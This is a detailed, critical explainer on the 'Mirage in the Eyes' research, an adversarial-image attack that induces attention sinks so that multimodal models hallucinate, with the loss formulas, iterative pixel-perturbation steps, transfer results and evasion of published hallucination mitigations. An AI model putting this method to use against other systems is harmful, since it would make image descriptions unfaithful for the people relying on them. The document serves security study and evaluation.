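# Mirage in the Eyes: an attack that uses attention sinks to make multimodal AI models hallucinate

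## Multimodal models, attention sinks and adversarial images

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as input alongside text. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to alter an image almost invisibly so that a multimodal model makes more things up when describing it. The attack is untargeted, which means the attacker can't control what the model makes up.

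The lead author, Yining Wang, and four of the co-authors work at Fudan University; the other four work at Alibaba Group. The paper went online in January 2025, and Wang and colleagues presented it in Seattle that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. They tried the attack on four open models and two commercial ones. Earlier attacks on multimodal models were mostly designed to produce harmful output, and many of them needed a target answer written in advance. This attack doesn't need one because it exploits attention sinks inside the model, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning warrants.

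### From picture to text

The multimodal models that the attack targets have three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts those lists into a form the language model can process. In some models the adapter is a simple linear projection, and in others it is a small transformer module (a Q-Former) that gathers information from the image through a set of learned queries. Finally, the language model receives one long sequence of tokens, the units it processes. The tokens that encode the image come first, followed by the tokens of the user's text, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks.

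The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy search takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate answers at once and keeps those with the best overall scores, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens. The model appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the calculation until it produces a special token that ends the answer. By the third or fourth sentence of a description, the nearest context is therefore the model's own text, and the image is far back in the sequence.

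In this setting, a hallucination is content in the answer that does not match the image. It can be an object that is not there, a wrong attribute such as a colour, or a wrong relationship between things. Wang and colleagues open with a photograph of two men competing for a frisbee in a park. The model's description starts with the frisbee but later adds several balls scattered around the scene and a car parked in the background, none of which are in the photograph. These details are plausible for a park, so a reader who cannot see the photograph would have trouble catching the error.

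Researchers have offered several explanations for such errors. One is that when the image encoder is weak, a strong language model relies too much on common patterns in language, so it describes bananas as yellow even when the picture shows green ones. Another is that certain objects appear together too often in the training data. Wang and colleagues instead studied how the model distributes its attention as it generates text.

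### Attention, and why it pools

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. The current token supplies a list of numbers called a query, and every visible token supplies a key. Multiplying the two gives a score, which is high when query and key match well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

share of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

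Suppose four tokens are visible, with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, the exponentials sum to about 62.8, and the attention shares are roughly 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The first token gets about twenty times as much attention as each of the others because its score is three points higher.

Each token also has a value, which is a third list of numbers. The model weights each value by its token's share and adds up the results, so a token with a very large share contributes almost nothing if its value is close to zero. The model repeats this calculation in every layer, using many parallel units called heads.

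Researchers display the shares as a grid called an attention map, with a row for each token that is attending and a column for each token that receives attention. If the same token receives 0.87 in row after row, its column appears as a bright vertical line. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, identifies the essential property of a sink as the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it means. High attention alone is not enough, because a word that the rest of the answer depends on should also get a lot of attention.

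The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax forces the attention shares to sum to one. If all four scores in the example fell to −10, each token would still get 0.25, so attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which gave the phenomenon its name, found that this spare attention goes largely to the first tokens of the sequence. The paper's explanation is that a language model only attends backwards, so the first tokens are visible from every later position and are the easiest for training to turn into sinks.

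They had good evidence that position mattered more than meaning. To save memory, they ran the model Llama-2-13B on a long book while storing only the latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was still only 5.60.

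Later experiments and a mathematical proof support the softmax explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters when softmax was replaced with a function whose outputs need not sum to one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analyzed a small task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, it would have to shrink their values to almost nothing to output zero, which would leave it nothing to average when the trigger appeared. A model whose attention weights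 need not sum to one can do the task without a sink. For deeper softmax models, the proof shows only that a sink must appear in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

### Three kinds of sink

The sinks in these studies are at the start of the sequence. Multimodal models can also have sinks among the tokens that encode the image and in the answer the model is writing. The evidence is against treating all of these sinks as the same thing, even though they all produce columns in the attention map.

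*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes first-token sinks as storing extra attention without contributing to the values that the model adds up. Multimodal models inherit these sinks from the language model they contain.

**Image sinks** are image tokens that take a large share of attention whatever the text is about. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that these tokens stay in the same places whether the model is processing the word "knife" or "cup". They have unusually large values in the same few internal dimensions as the first token of the text. When the researchers removed the image sinks, the model performed about as well as before.

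Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, extended this to ten recent models and found substantial image sinks in seven. In four of the seven, they edited the keys of the sink tokens so that the tokens stopped attracting attention. The attention returned to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In the other three models, all from the Gemma-4 family, most layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. Those layers can't reach the text's sink, so image tokens serve as sinks instead. These image tokens carry values of ordinary size, so the model does use them.

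Even image sinks within a single model may differ. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated sinks that arise in the language model from sinks that the image encoder passes on. They found that the encoder's sinks carry a coarse summary of the picture. In 300 photographs of cats, these tokens mapped mostly to words related to cats. Keeping only the encoder's sinks worked well for questions about the whole scene, and removing them helped with questions about local detail.

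**Response sinks**, the kind the attack induces, form inside the answer, often on punctuation. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) identified them in multimodal models in *OPERA*, which also proposes a way to reduce hallucination, and called them summary tokens. They saw columns of high attention form on full stops and quotation marks, and found that invented content often began within the next ten tokens. When they split long answers about 5,000 photographs at the summary tokens, the pieces that came after more summary tokens contained more hallucinated objects.

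They suggest that such a token summarizes what came before it, and that later tokens then rely on this summary and neglect the image. A single token cannot hold everything in the picture, so the model fills the gaps with common associations, such as adding cars after it has mentioned a road. The counts do not settle whether this hypothesis is right, because text that follows many summary tokens also comes late in a long answer, and models may drift from the image there for other reasons.

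*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five steps after a sink token. But its method identifies sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and", without measuring attention. Commas, full stops and "and" are so common in descriptive English that a large part of any caption, accurate or not, lies within five tokens of one. The figure is hard to interpret without the same percentage for correct words.

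If Huang and colleagues are right, a response sink serves a different purpose from a first-token sink, because the first token has nothing before it to summarise. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models in general, noting that punctuation tokens that become sinks often collect information from the text before them and so cannot always serve purely as a place to dump attention. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found sinks in several text-only models that form only in the middle layers, draw less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. These may not be the same as response sinks in multimodal models, but they show that sinks within one network can differ in origin and lifespan.

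A finding about one kind of sink therefore may not hold for another. Removing image sinks has little effect on a model, but response sinks may still be harmful. Ran-Milo's proof that a first-token sink is unavoidable in one task does not establish whether a model needs a sink on a comma halfway through a caption.

### Adversarial images and the threat model

An adversarial image is an image with a small, computed change meant to make a model err. A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 of them. The model's attention scores are a differentiable function of those numbers. Someone who has a copy of the model can therefore compute a gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower a chosen quantity. The attacker shifts every value slightly in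 the direction that moves this quantity as intended, runs the model again and repeats the process. About 150,000 such shifts can together change the quantity substantially, even though each has little effect by itself.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Wang and colleagues used budgets of 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction.

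Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, which the companies that sell commercial models do not provide. An attacker can instead compute the adversarial image on an open model, called the surrogate, and then show it to another model. An attack is white-box if its target is the surrogate itself, and black-box if its target is another model whose internals the attacker cannot see. An adversarial image's effect on a model other than its surrogate is called transfer. Transfer is not guaranteed, because the gradients are computed only for the surrogate, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

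The paper's threat model assumes that the attacker has full access to an open surrogate model but no access to the internals of the target, which may filter its inputs or use some method against hallucination. The attacker wants to make the target's answers less faithful to the image without anyone noticing, so the answers must stay fluent and useful. Garbled grammar or unusual length would reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues point to an earlier attack that delayed the token that ends an answer, which made answers eight times longer and therefore easy to detect.

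Mirage in the Eyes presents the attack as a threat to applications that accept uploaded pictures, such as AI assistants, customer service and document analysis, and also mentions autonomous driving. The attack is untargeted, so it can make a model's descriptions less reliable in general, but an attacker cannot use it to make the model overlook a particular stop sign or misread a particular invoice. A person who uploads a doctored picture to an assistant is usually the one who reads the reply, so the harm depends on the picture reaching someone else's model, or on the answer reaching a reader or program that doesn't check it against the image.

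## How the attack turns an attention sink into an adversarial image

Wang and colleagues argue that, with unaltered images, response sinks tend to form where a model's answer shifts from describing the image to guessing. They trace this pattern to instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. The attack builds on their claim, which implies that an image that causes more sinks should also cause more hallucination.

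### Answers that drift away from the picture

"Mirage in the Eyes" examines two public instruction-tuning datasets. For LLaVA-Instruct-150k, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and the coordinates of the objects in each photograph. For ALLaVA-4V, the answers came from GPT-4V, a version that takes images as input. LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and InstructBLIP, three of the four open models that the paper later attacks, were trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150k.

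Answers in both datasets generally begin with what is in the picture and then move on to something else. A description of children working on laptops in a classroom ends with a remark about the modern atmosphere. Another, of a red vintage car at an exhibition, goes on to describe the stalls behind it and the lettering on a banner. One answer explains that some zebras are in their surroundings because they live in a zoo, then turns to the educational work of zoos. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and GPT-4V add this material because they are good at making associations and try to be helpful.

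To measure the drift, they used CLIPScore. A separate model called CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In both datasets, the score fell markedly after the first few sentences.

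A sentence with a low score can still be true. The remark about zoos is true, and the lettering on the banner may be correct too. According to Wang and colleagues, the problem arises when a model trains on these answers. If its image encoder cannot make out the banner, the model still learns to end a description with details of that sort, and so learns to write about things its encoder cannot detect.

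When Wang and colleagues asked models to describe photographs from another dataset, Visual Genome, the CLIPScore fell in the same way with beam search, greedy search and nucleus sampling. They then located the sinks by looking for columns in the attention maps, and found that the text after a sink had a clearly lower average score than the text before it. MiniGPT-4 showed the same drop. They describe its training data as closed-source, and take the result as a sign that the problem is widespread.

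### What a sink might pass on

Up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers were punctuation marks, articles or other tokens with little content. Wang and colleagues explain why such tokens matter by building on Huang and colleagues' idea that the tokens summarize what came before them. They compare this to language models that classify the sentiment of a text, which gather information in label words such as "positive", and to vision transformers, which store information about the whole picture in a few background patches.

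Mirage in the Eyes takes its own evidence from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. It averages the hidden states of all the input tokens, image and text together, and compares this average with the hidden state of each token in the answer. The hidden states of sinks resembled the average much more closely than those of other answer tokens did.

Wang and colleagues infer that a sink summarizes part of the input and carries it forward. Like Huang and colleagues, they think that later tokens use this summary in place of the image and that the summary loses detail. They also speculate that the model may have learned to fill the summary with trivial or wrong information, because the second half of a training answer is often only loosely related to its image.

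Resemblance to an average is fairly weak evidence for this. It doesn't show which facts about the picture a token carries, or whether the token summarizes the picture faithfully. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KVSmooth*, suggest another reason for the resemblance. A token that spreads its attention evenly over everything before it has a hidden state close to the average of the earlier ones. That state is at a small angle to those of most other tokens, which makes them likely to attend to it. On this account, a token becomes a sink because it is close to the average, whether or not later tokens get anything useful from it. Jiang and colleagues also believe that sinks increase hallucination, but they found only a weak correlation between evenly spread attention and high scores for invented objects.

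### Errors come late anyway

CLIPScore may drop after a sink only because that text comes later in the answer, and the same objection applies to the counts by Huang and colleagues. If the score declines through the whole answer, splitting the answer at almost any token in the middle will give a lower average for the second part. A better test, which Wang and colleagues do not report, would compare sentences at the same position in an answer, some that follow a sink and some that don't.

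Errors become more common later in an answer. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that they tended to gather in the latter part of long answers, where a concise segment gave way to "a divergence of imagination". Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, point to a possible reason, citing analyses which found that as an answer goes on, models tend to rely more on the preceding text and can rely less on the image.

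One error may also lead to another. For example, a model that has invented a table may then describe plates on it. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) controlled for this by counting only the first hallucination in each answer. For each sentence position, it divided that count by the number of answers long enough to reach it, and later sentences were still more prone to error. Later sentences may also cover harder material, since *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) found that models tend to leave finer details for the later part of a caption.

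Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, went further and changed the input. Using three models and 500 photographs, they cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In a separate test, they put two sentences about the picture into the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the answer. They argue that a model describes what it can recognize and, when that runs out, fills in the rest from context. It runs out sooner when the picture is cropped or the prompt has already covered the main objects.

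This means a sink at the turn could be a by-product of the change in the text rather than its cause. Sinks could still play a role, and they might also form earlier, when a model runs out of things to describe. Creating sinks on purpose is a more direct test than watching for them, though an attack that does this by altering the picture also changes the visual information the model receives.

### One round of the attack

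The attacker needs a picture, a prompt such as a request for a detailed description, and an open surrogate model. In each round, the surrogate answers the prompt, and the attacker measures how close the answer is to having a strong attention sink, then changes the picture slightly to bring the answer closer.

The first task is to choose a token in the answer. The attacker averages the hidden states of all the input tokens and computes how similar each answer token is to that average:

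*s*ᵢ = sim(*h*ᵢ, *h̄*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the hidden state of answer token *i*, and *h̄* is the average over the input. The attacker picks the token with the highest *s*. According to the hypothesis, this token is the most likely to become a sink, though it may not be one yet.

Two quantities then measure how far this token is from behaving like a sink. Both are losses, which means that the attacker wants them to be low. The **attention loss** is a cross-entropy, a standard penalty in machine learning for giving too small a share to the desired option. The desired option here is the chosen token. In its usual averaged form, the loss is:

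L(attention) = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(*a*ⱼ)

where *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that token *j* gives to the chosen token, and the sum runs over the *n* tokens from the chosen one to the end of the answer. A token that gives it a share of 0.10 adds a penalty of about 2.30, while one that gives it 0.80 adds only about 0.22.

The logarithm favours attention spread evenly across the tokens attending to the chosen token over attention concentrated in one of them. Suppose three tokens give the chosen token shares of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The loss is about 1.61. If each gave it a third, the total attention would be the same, but the loss would fall to about 1.10. Because softmax makes each token's shares sum to one, any extra attention to the chosen token has to come from somewhere else. The attacker hopes it comes from the image, but the formula doesn't require this. Some could come from the sink at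 the start of the sequence, where it had little effect anyway.

The **embedding loss** concerns the token's hidden state:

L(embedding) = max(0, σ − *s*)

Here *s* is the chosen token's similarity to the averaged input, and σ is a threshold that Wang and colleagues set for each model based on the sinks they observed. If σ were 0.5, a similarity of 0.3 would give a penalty of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.5 or more would give no penalty.

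This form sets a minimum similarity but no maximum, so a token at 0.9 adds no more loss than one at 0.5. Contrary to what Wang and colleagues say, it therefore doesn't ensure that the token holds only incomplete and misleading information. The loss stops raising the similarity once the token reaches the threshold, but the attention loss may still raise it further. It also isn't obvious why making a sink resemble the input more should make things worse, if sinks do harm because they lose information about the input.

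The attacker adds the two losses, with a weight α on the second:

total loss = L(attention) + α × L(embedding)

The attacker uses the gradient of this total to shift every pixel value by a small step in the direction that lowers the total, then pulls back any value that exceeds the perturbation budget.

The surrogate then answers again using the altered image, which starts the next round. The gradient treats the words of the current answer as fixed because the model's choice of each token is discrete and can't be differentiated. The wording can change only when the model writes a new answer, and the attacker then chooses a token again. Wang and colleagues found that sentence structure changes little between rounds, so the chosen token tends to stay in the same position for several rounds. They don't fix the position in advance because they want an image that encourages sinks in general, and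 the attacker can't know how long the target model's answer will be or which decoding rule it will use.

The attack needs no target text because neither loss specifies particular words. An attack designed to make a model produce a certain sentence has to measure how probable that sentence is, so someone has to write it first. Here, the attacker needs only the surrogate's attention scores and hidden states for the text it has just generated, and doesn't even need to know what is in the picture. The losses reward sinks and don't measure whether the answers are true, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the answers contain more errors.

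### The breakfast photograph

Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with a photograph of a man eating cereal at a table, using LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate. They show the answer at four points:

| Step | Sink token | Detail in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "items" | a cup of cereal among the food on the table |
| 3 | "is" | the man is holding a spoon |
| 10 | "hand" | the man is holding a bowl in his hand |
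| 18 | a full stop | a woman, not a man, is sitting at the table |

The sink moves from a word with a concrete meaning to a punctuation mark (the paper's text calls it a comma, but the printed answer shows a full stop). Wang and colleagues think this fits their analysis, since most natural sinks carry little content. They point out three errors that appear along the way: the cup, the bowl in the man's hand, and the woman.

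The word order makes the example less convincing, because a sink can affect only the text that comes after it. The cup comes after "items", so that sink could have caused it. But "woman" is the fifth word of the answer at step 18, before any full stop, so the sink shown there cannot have caused that error. Nor can "hand" explain the bowl, because it is the last word of the phrase that describes the bowl. Sinks from earlier rounds can't be responsible either, since only the picture carries over from one round to the next. The altered pixels may have changed how the model perceived the man, or there may have been other sinks that the illustration doesn't mark.

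The same altered picture also shows how little control the attacker has over the errors. When Wang and colleagues gave it to InstructBLIP, the model again described a man, this time holding an open box of cereal, and then mentioned bread and rows of chairs along the walls.

Wang and colleagues release their code only on request and only for research, and they keep the adversarial images confidential to prevent harm. They emailed their findings and some examples to the providers of the commercial models they tested, including OpenAI and Google. These restrictions make misuse harder, but they also keep other researchers from downloading the images to check how often the errors appear after the sinks.

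## Measured effects on open and commercial models

Wang and colleagues counted the errors in the models' answers with and without the attack. The altered images typically made the open models' captions four or five percentage points less accurate. By the same count, though, about half or more of the sentences about unaltered images already contained an error. There is much less evidence on commercial models.

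### Counting the errors

The four open models were InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, each built around a language model with about seven billion parameters. The pictures came from HalluBench, a benchmark based on part of the Visual Genome dataset. The attack ran for 30 rounds on each picture, and the models then received the prompt "Please describe this image in detail."

HalluBench includes written descriptions of the regions of each picture and extra facts from human annotators. GPT-4 compared every sentence of a caption with these notes and labelled it hallucinated, correct or impossible to judge. Wang and colleagues report two percentages, averaged over all the captions. HSR is the share of a caption's sentences that are hallucinated, and HWR is the share of its words.

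GPT-4 evaluates each sentence as a whole, so HWR probably counts every word in a sentence as hallucinated if the sentence contains an error. If so, a caption with an HWR of 75% could still describe most of the picture correctly.

An older metric called CHAIR doesn't need a language model as judge, but it covers only 80 classes of object and ignores attributes and relationships. GPT-4 can assess any sentence, but it relies on the annotators' notes, which are incomplete. It has instructions to look especially for claims about things the notes don't mention, so it may count a caption as hallucinated for correctly mentioning an unlisted bench. This inflates the rates for both unaltered and altered pictures, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

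One published example uses a picture of a dog leaping for a frisbee. InstructBLIP's caption for the clean picture set the scene at a swimming pool surrounded by "at least 13 chairs and 10 benches", a count that may itself be invented. When given the altered picture, the model still described the dog and the frisbee but placed them in a stadium, with a large audience enjoying the show. Each setting appears in the fourth sentence of its caption, and the audience follows naturally once the model has written "stadium". Both captions would seem plausible to a reader who couldn't see the picture.

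Other changes were smaller. LLaVA-1.5 added a person at the foot of a clock tower to its description, and Shikra described a bowl of banana slices as a bowl with a banana, bread and carrots.

### White-box results

In the white-box tests with beam search, HSR was already 53% to 63% on clean images. The attack raised it by 4.9 to 6.5 percentage points at the most effective of the three perturbation budgets.

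"Mirage in the Eyes" reports that up to 75.74% of the words in captions were hallucinated, a figure measured on LLaVA-1.5 with beam search and an attack budget of 5. The share of hallucinated words was already 71.68% for clean pictures, so the attack added about four percentage points. Because the captions also became shorter, falling from 116 words to 108 on average, the average number of hallucinated words per caption fell from 79 to 75.

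Switching LLaVA-1.5 from greedy to beam search decoding raised its HSR on clean pictures from 45.17% to 59.62%, a larger increase than any set of altered pictures caused in any undefended open model.

With greedy search, the largest white-box gains ranged from 3.67 points for InstructBLIP to 10.32 for Shikra. With nucleus sampling, they ranged from 6.92 to 8.74 points, and the largest attack budget had the greatest effect on all four models. Larger budgets did not always have larger effects elsewhere. With greedy search, for example, MiniGPT-4 made fewer errors at a budget of 8 than at a budget of 2.

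### Comparison with random noise

Any change to a picture might confuse a model, so Wang and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise of the same magnitude. The table gives each method's highest change in HSR across the three budgets, in percentage points.

| Model | Decoding | Clean HSR | Attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 62.91% | +5.50 | +0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 59.62% | +5.45 | −0.50 |
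| MiniGPT-4 | Beam search | 58.13% | +6.46 | +5.22 |
| Shikra | Beam search | 52.95% | +4.93 | +3.12 |
| InstructBLIP | Nucleus sampling | 49.39% | +6.92 | −1.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nucleus sampling | 48.03% | +7.64 | +1.84 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Nucleus sampling | 54.00% | +7.27 | +1.52 |
| Shikra | Nucleus sampling | 48.24% | +8.74 | −1.41 |

With nucleus sampling, the attack is far more effective than noise on every model. With beam search, noise comes close to the attack on MiniGPT-4 and is more than half as effective on Shikra. The paper compares the attack's best result with each level of noise separately. This favors the attack, because the highest of three results tends to be high partly by chance.

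The attack raised HSR in all 36 combinations of model, decoding rule and budget, while noise raised it in 15 and lowered it in 21. On average, the attack raised HSR by about 4.4 points and noise lowered it by about half a point. Both were measured against the same clean baselines, so an unusually low baseline can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the attack has a real effect, though any single figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't state how many pictures they used. The noise results are a rough guide to the uncertainty. Noise alone changed HSR by between −5.04 and +5.22 points, so a three-point gain for one model at one budget means little.

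The comparison also doesn't show why the attack works. A computed change does more harm than a random one of the same size, but a change computed to distort the image in some other way, without targeting attention sinks, might do as much harm.

### Human judges and fluency

To check GPT-4's labels, two human experts marked the hallucinated parts of captions from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, for both clean pictures and pictures altered with a budget of 8. For MiniGPT-4, the attack raised HSR by 2.78 points based on the experts' labels and 2.96 points based on GPT-4's. The gap was wider for LLaVA-1.5, with increases of 5.14 and 7.87 points, respectively.

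The experts also found fewer errors overall than GPT-4 did. For example, they put MiniGPT-4's HSR on clean pictures at 49.32%, compared with GPT-4's 54.42%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the annotators' notes cover only part of each picture. The experts also found that the attack increased hallucinations, but for LLaVA-1.5 the increase was about a third smaller than the one GPT-4 found. The published results are averages of the two experts' ratings, with no figure for how often they agreed.

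The attacker also needs the captions to read normally. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the captions' grammar, word choice and sentence structure, and GPT-2, an older language model, to measure their perplexity. They report that the captions stayed fluent by both measures. Captions of altered pictures were also about as long as the others in most tests.

Wang and colleagues also say that the answers kept a high level of "semantic accuracy" and usefulness, but neither measure can show this. GPT-4 received only the caption and instructions to rate its fluency, and perplexity depends only on the text, so a well-written description of the wrong scene would score well on both.

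### Transfer to other open models

In practice, transfer matters more to an attacker than the white-box results. Wang and colleagues tested the images computed on each of the four models on the other three. The table gives the change in HSR with beam search, in percentage points, with the white-box results in brackets.

| Surrogate | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
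| InstructBLIP | (+5.50) | +3.68 | −0.20 | +3.19 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.05 | (+6.46) | +1.22 | +5.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.46 | +2.66 | (+2.74) | +10.90 |
| Shikra | +4.57 | +2.73 | +5.15 | (+3.36) |

The strongest transfer was from LLaVA-1.5 to Shikra, where HSR rose by 10.90 points and HWR by 12.74. Wang and colleagues highlight these gains in their introduction. The weakest was from InstructBLIP to LLaVA-1.5, where HSR and HWR both fell by 0.20 points. Five of the twelve transfers changed HSR by less than three points, well within the range produced by random noise.

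Much of the variation corresponds to whether two models share an image encoder. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA-ViT-g/14, while LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use CLIP-ViT-L/14. In the table, the pictures from each surrogate transferred best to the model that shares its encoder, although the margin was less than a point for three of the four. The pattern is clearer across all three decoding rules, where transfer raised HSR by an average of 6.8 points between models with the same encoder and 3.0 points between models with different encoders.

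Wang and colleagues think that models with the same encoder have similar hidden states, so a picture that disturbs attention in one will disturb it in the others. A simpler possibility is that the altered pixels distort the encoder's output, which every model with that encoder relies on. That could cause errors whether or not a sink forms later in the answer.

The results for Shikra give some support to this second explanation. Pictures computed on LLaVA-1.5 did more damage to Shikra than pictures computed on Shikra itself under all three decoding rules. If most of the harm came from sinks that the attacker tuned to a particular model, Shikra's own pictures should have worked best. However, effective changes may just be easier to compute on LLaVA-1.5.

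### Short questions

Captions give a sink plenty of later text to influence. Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require some outside knowledge. They chose questions with five human answers each and scored the models with the standard formula:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave the same answer ÷ 3, 1)

An answer that matches three or more people scores 1, while an answer that matches only one person scores a third.

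LLaVA-1.5 had the largest white-box loss, with accuracy falling 7.67 points, from 60.00% to 52.33%, at a budget of 8. Some transferred pictures caused larger losses, such as those computed on MiniGPT-4, which lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 9.00 points. But accuracy rose in 8 of the 48 combinations of surrogate, target and budget, by as much as 3.00 points when MiniGPT-4 received pictures computed on LLaVA-1.5.

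Wang and colleagues attribute the occasional rises to limitations in the human answers. But they scored the clean pictures against the same answers, so chance seems a more likely explanation. They say only that they used "a subset" of the benchmark, but the published scores move in steps of a third of a point, which is what a test of about 100 questions would produce. If that inferred number is right, the loss of 7.67 points amounts to about eight questions, and the rise of 3.00 points to three. They also report no comparison with random noise for this task.

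Accuracy fell in 40 of the 48 combinations, so the altered pictures probably make the models worse at answering questions. Attention sinks are a less natural explanation for this drop than for errors in captions, because an answer has to be very short to match a human answer exactly. That leaves little room for a sink to form and cause errors in the words after it. Distorted image features may be a better explanation, since they could affect even a one-word answer.

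### Commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The paper's abstract lists them as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but they are the smaller and cheaper versions.

HWR rose by 3.40 points on one commercial model and 5.32 on the other. Wang and colleagues also report lower accuracy on the OK-VQA questions. They take these results as a sign that the attack gets past any defences the companies had, but they didn't test the commercial models with random noise. Noise alone raised HWR by up to 5.29 points on the open models, so the attack itself may explain little of the commercial results.

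Human experts also sorted the errors into five types: the wrong main object, the wrong number of objects, wrong attributes or relationships, an invented thing described in detail, and an invented thing mentioned only in passing. The open models were more likely to invent things, while the commercial models more often got an attribute or relationship wrong. Getting an attribute wrong can still matter, for instance if a model describes a red light as green, but it is a less extreme error than inventing the stadium full of spectators.

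There appear to be no published tests of this attack on newer commercial models, although other image attacks have had some success on them. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a perturbation budget of 16 to steer captions towards a chosen text. They succeeded with 68% of pictures on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-5 mini and 35% on Gemini 3 Pro. *MIRAGE* (2026), an unrelated attack on AI agents that use websites, had success rates of 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

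## Mitigations tested, and whether sinks cause the errors

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack against five published methods for reducing hallucination and one of their own, which ends the answer before a sink appears. Two of the six act directly on sinks, so their results are also evidence about whether sinks cause the errors. If the altered images cause errors through sinks, suppressing the sinks should prevent most of those errors.

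### Five published methods

OPERA, by Huang and colleagues, looks for column-shaped patterns in the attention map during beam search and lowers the scores of candidate answers that show them. VCD runs the model on both the picture and a distorted copy, and lowers the scores of words that stay likely with the distorted copy, since they probably come from language patterns rather than the image.

Less is More and LRV-Instruction both retrain the model. Less is More teaches it to end its answer before it starts hallucinating. LRV-Instruction adds training examples with wrong instructions so that the model learns to recognize them. LURE uses a second multimodal model to correct the finished answer, without changing the original model.

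The table gives the share of hallucinated sentences (HSR) for clean images and for the most damaging of the three perturbation budgets.

| Model | Mitigation | Clean HSR | Worst attacked HSR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 50.27% | 55.86% | +5.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 51.38% | 62.42% | +11.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Less is More | 43.74% | 52.77% | +9.03 |
| MiniGPT-4 | OPERA | 43.71% | 60.78% | +17.07 |
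| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 67.19% | 71.43% | +4.24 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LURE | 48.57% | 59.97% | +11.40 |

The attack raised HSR in all 18 combinations of model, mitigation and budget. Wang and colleagues conclude that it broke every mitigation and brought hallucination back to the level of an undefended model, but HSR didn't always return to that level.

OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest exception. Its worst result under attack, 55.86%, is better than the 59.62% that undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored on clean images with beam search. But on MiniGPT-4, OPERA lost nearly all its benefit under attack. It had cut HSR on clean images by about 14 points, but at an attack budget of 5, the defended model scored 60.78% and the undefended one 61.02%.

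VCD and LURE also ended up above the undefended clean rates for every decoding rule. Less is More ended up above the clean rates for greedy search and nucleus sampling but below the rate for beam search. Wang and colleagues don't state which decoding rule they used with it.

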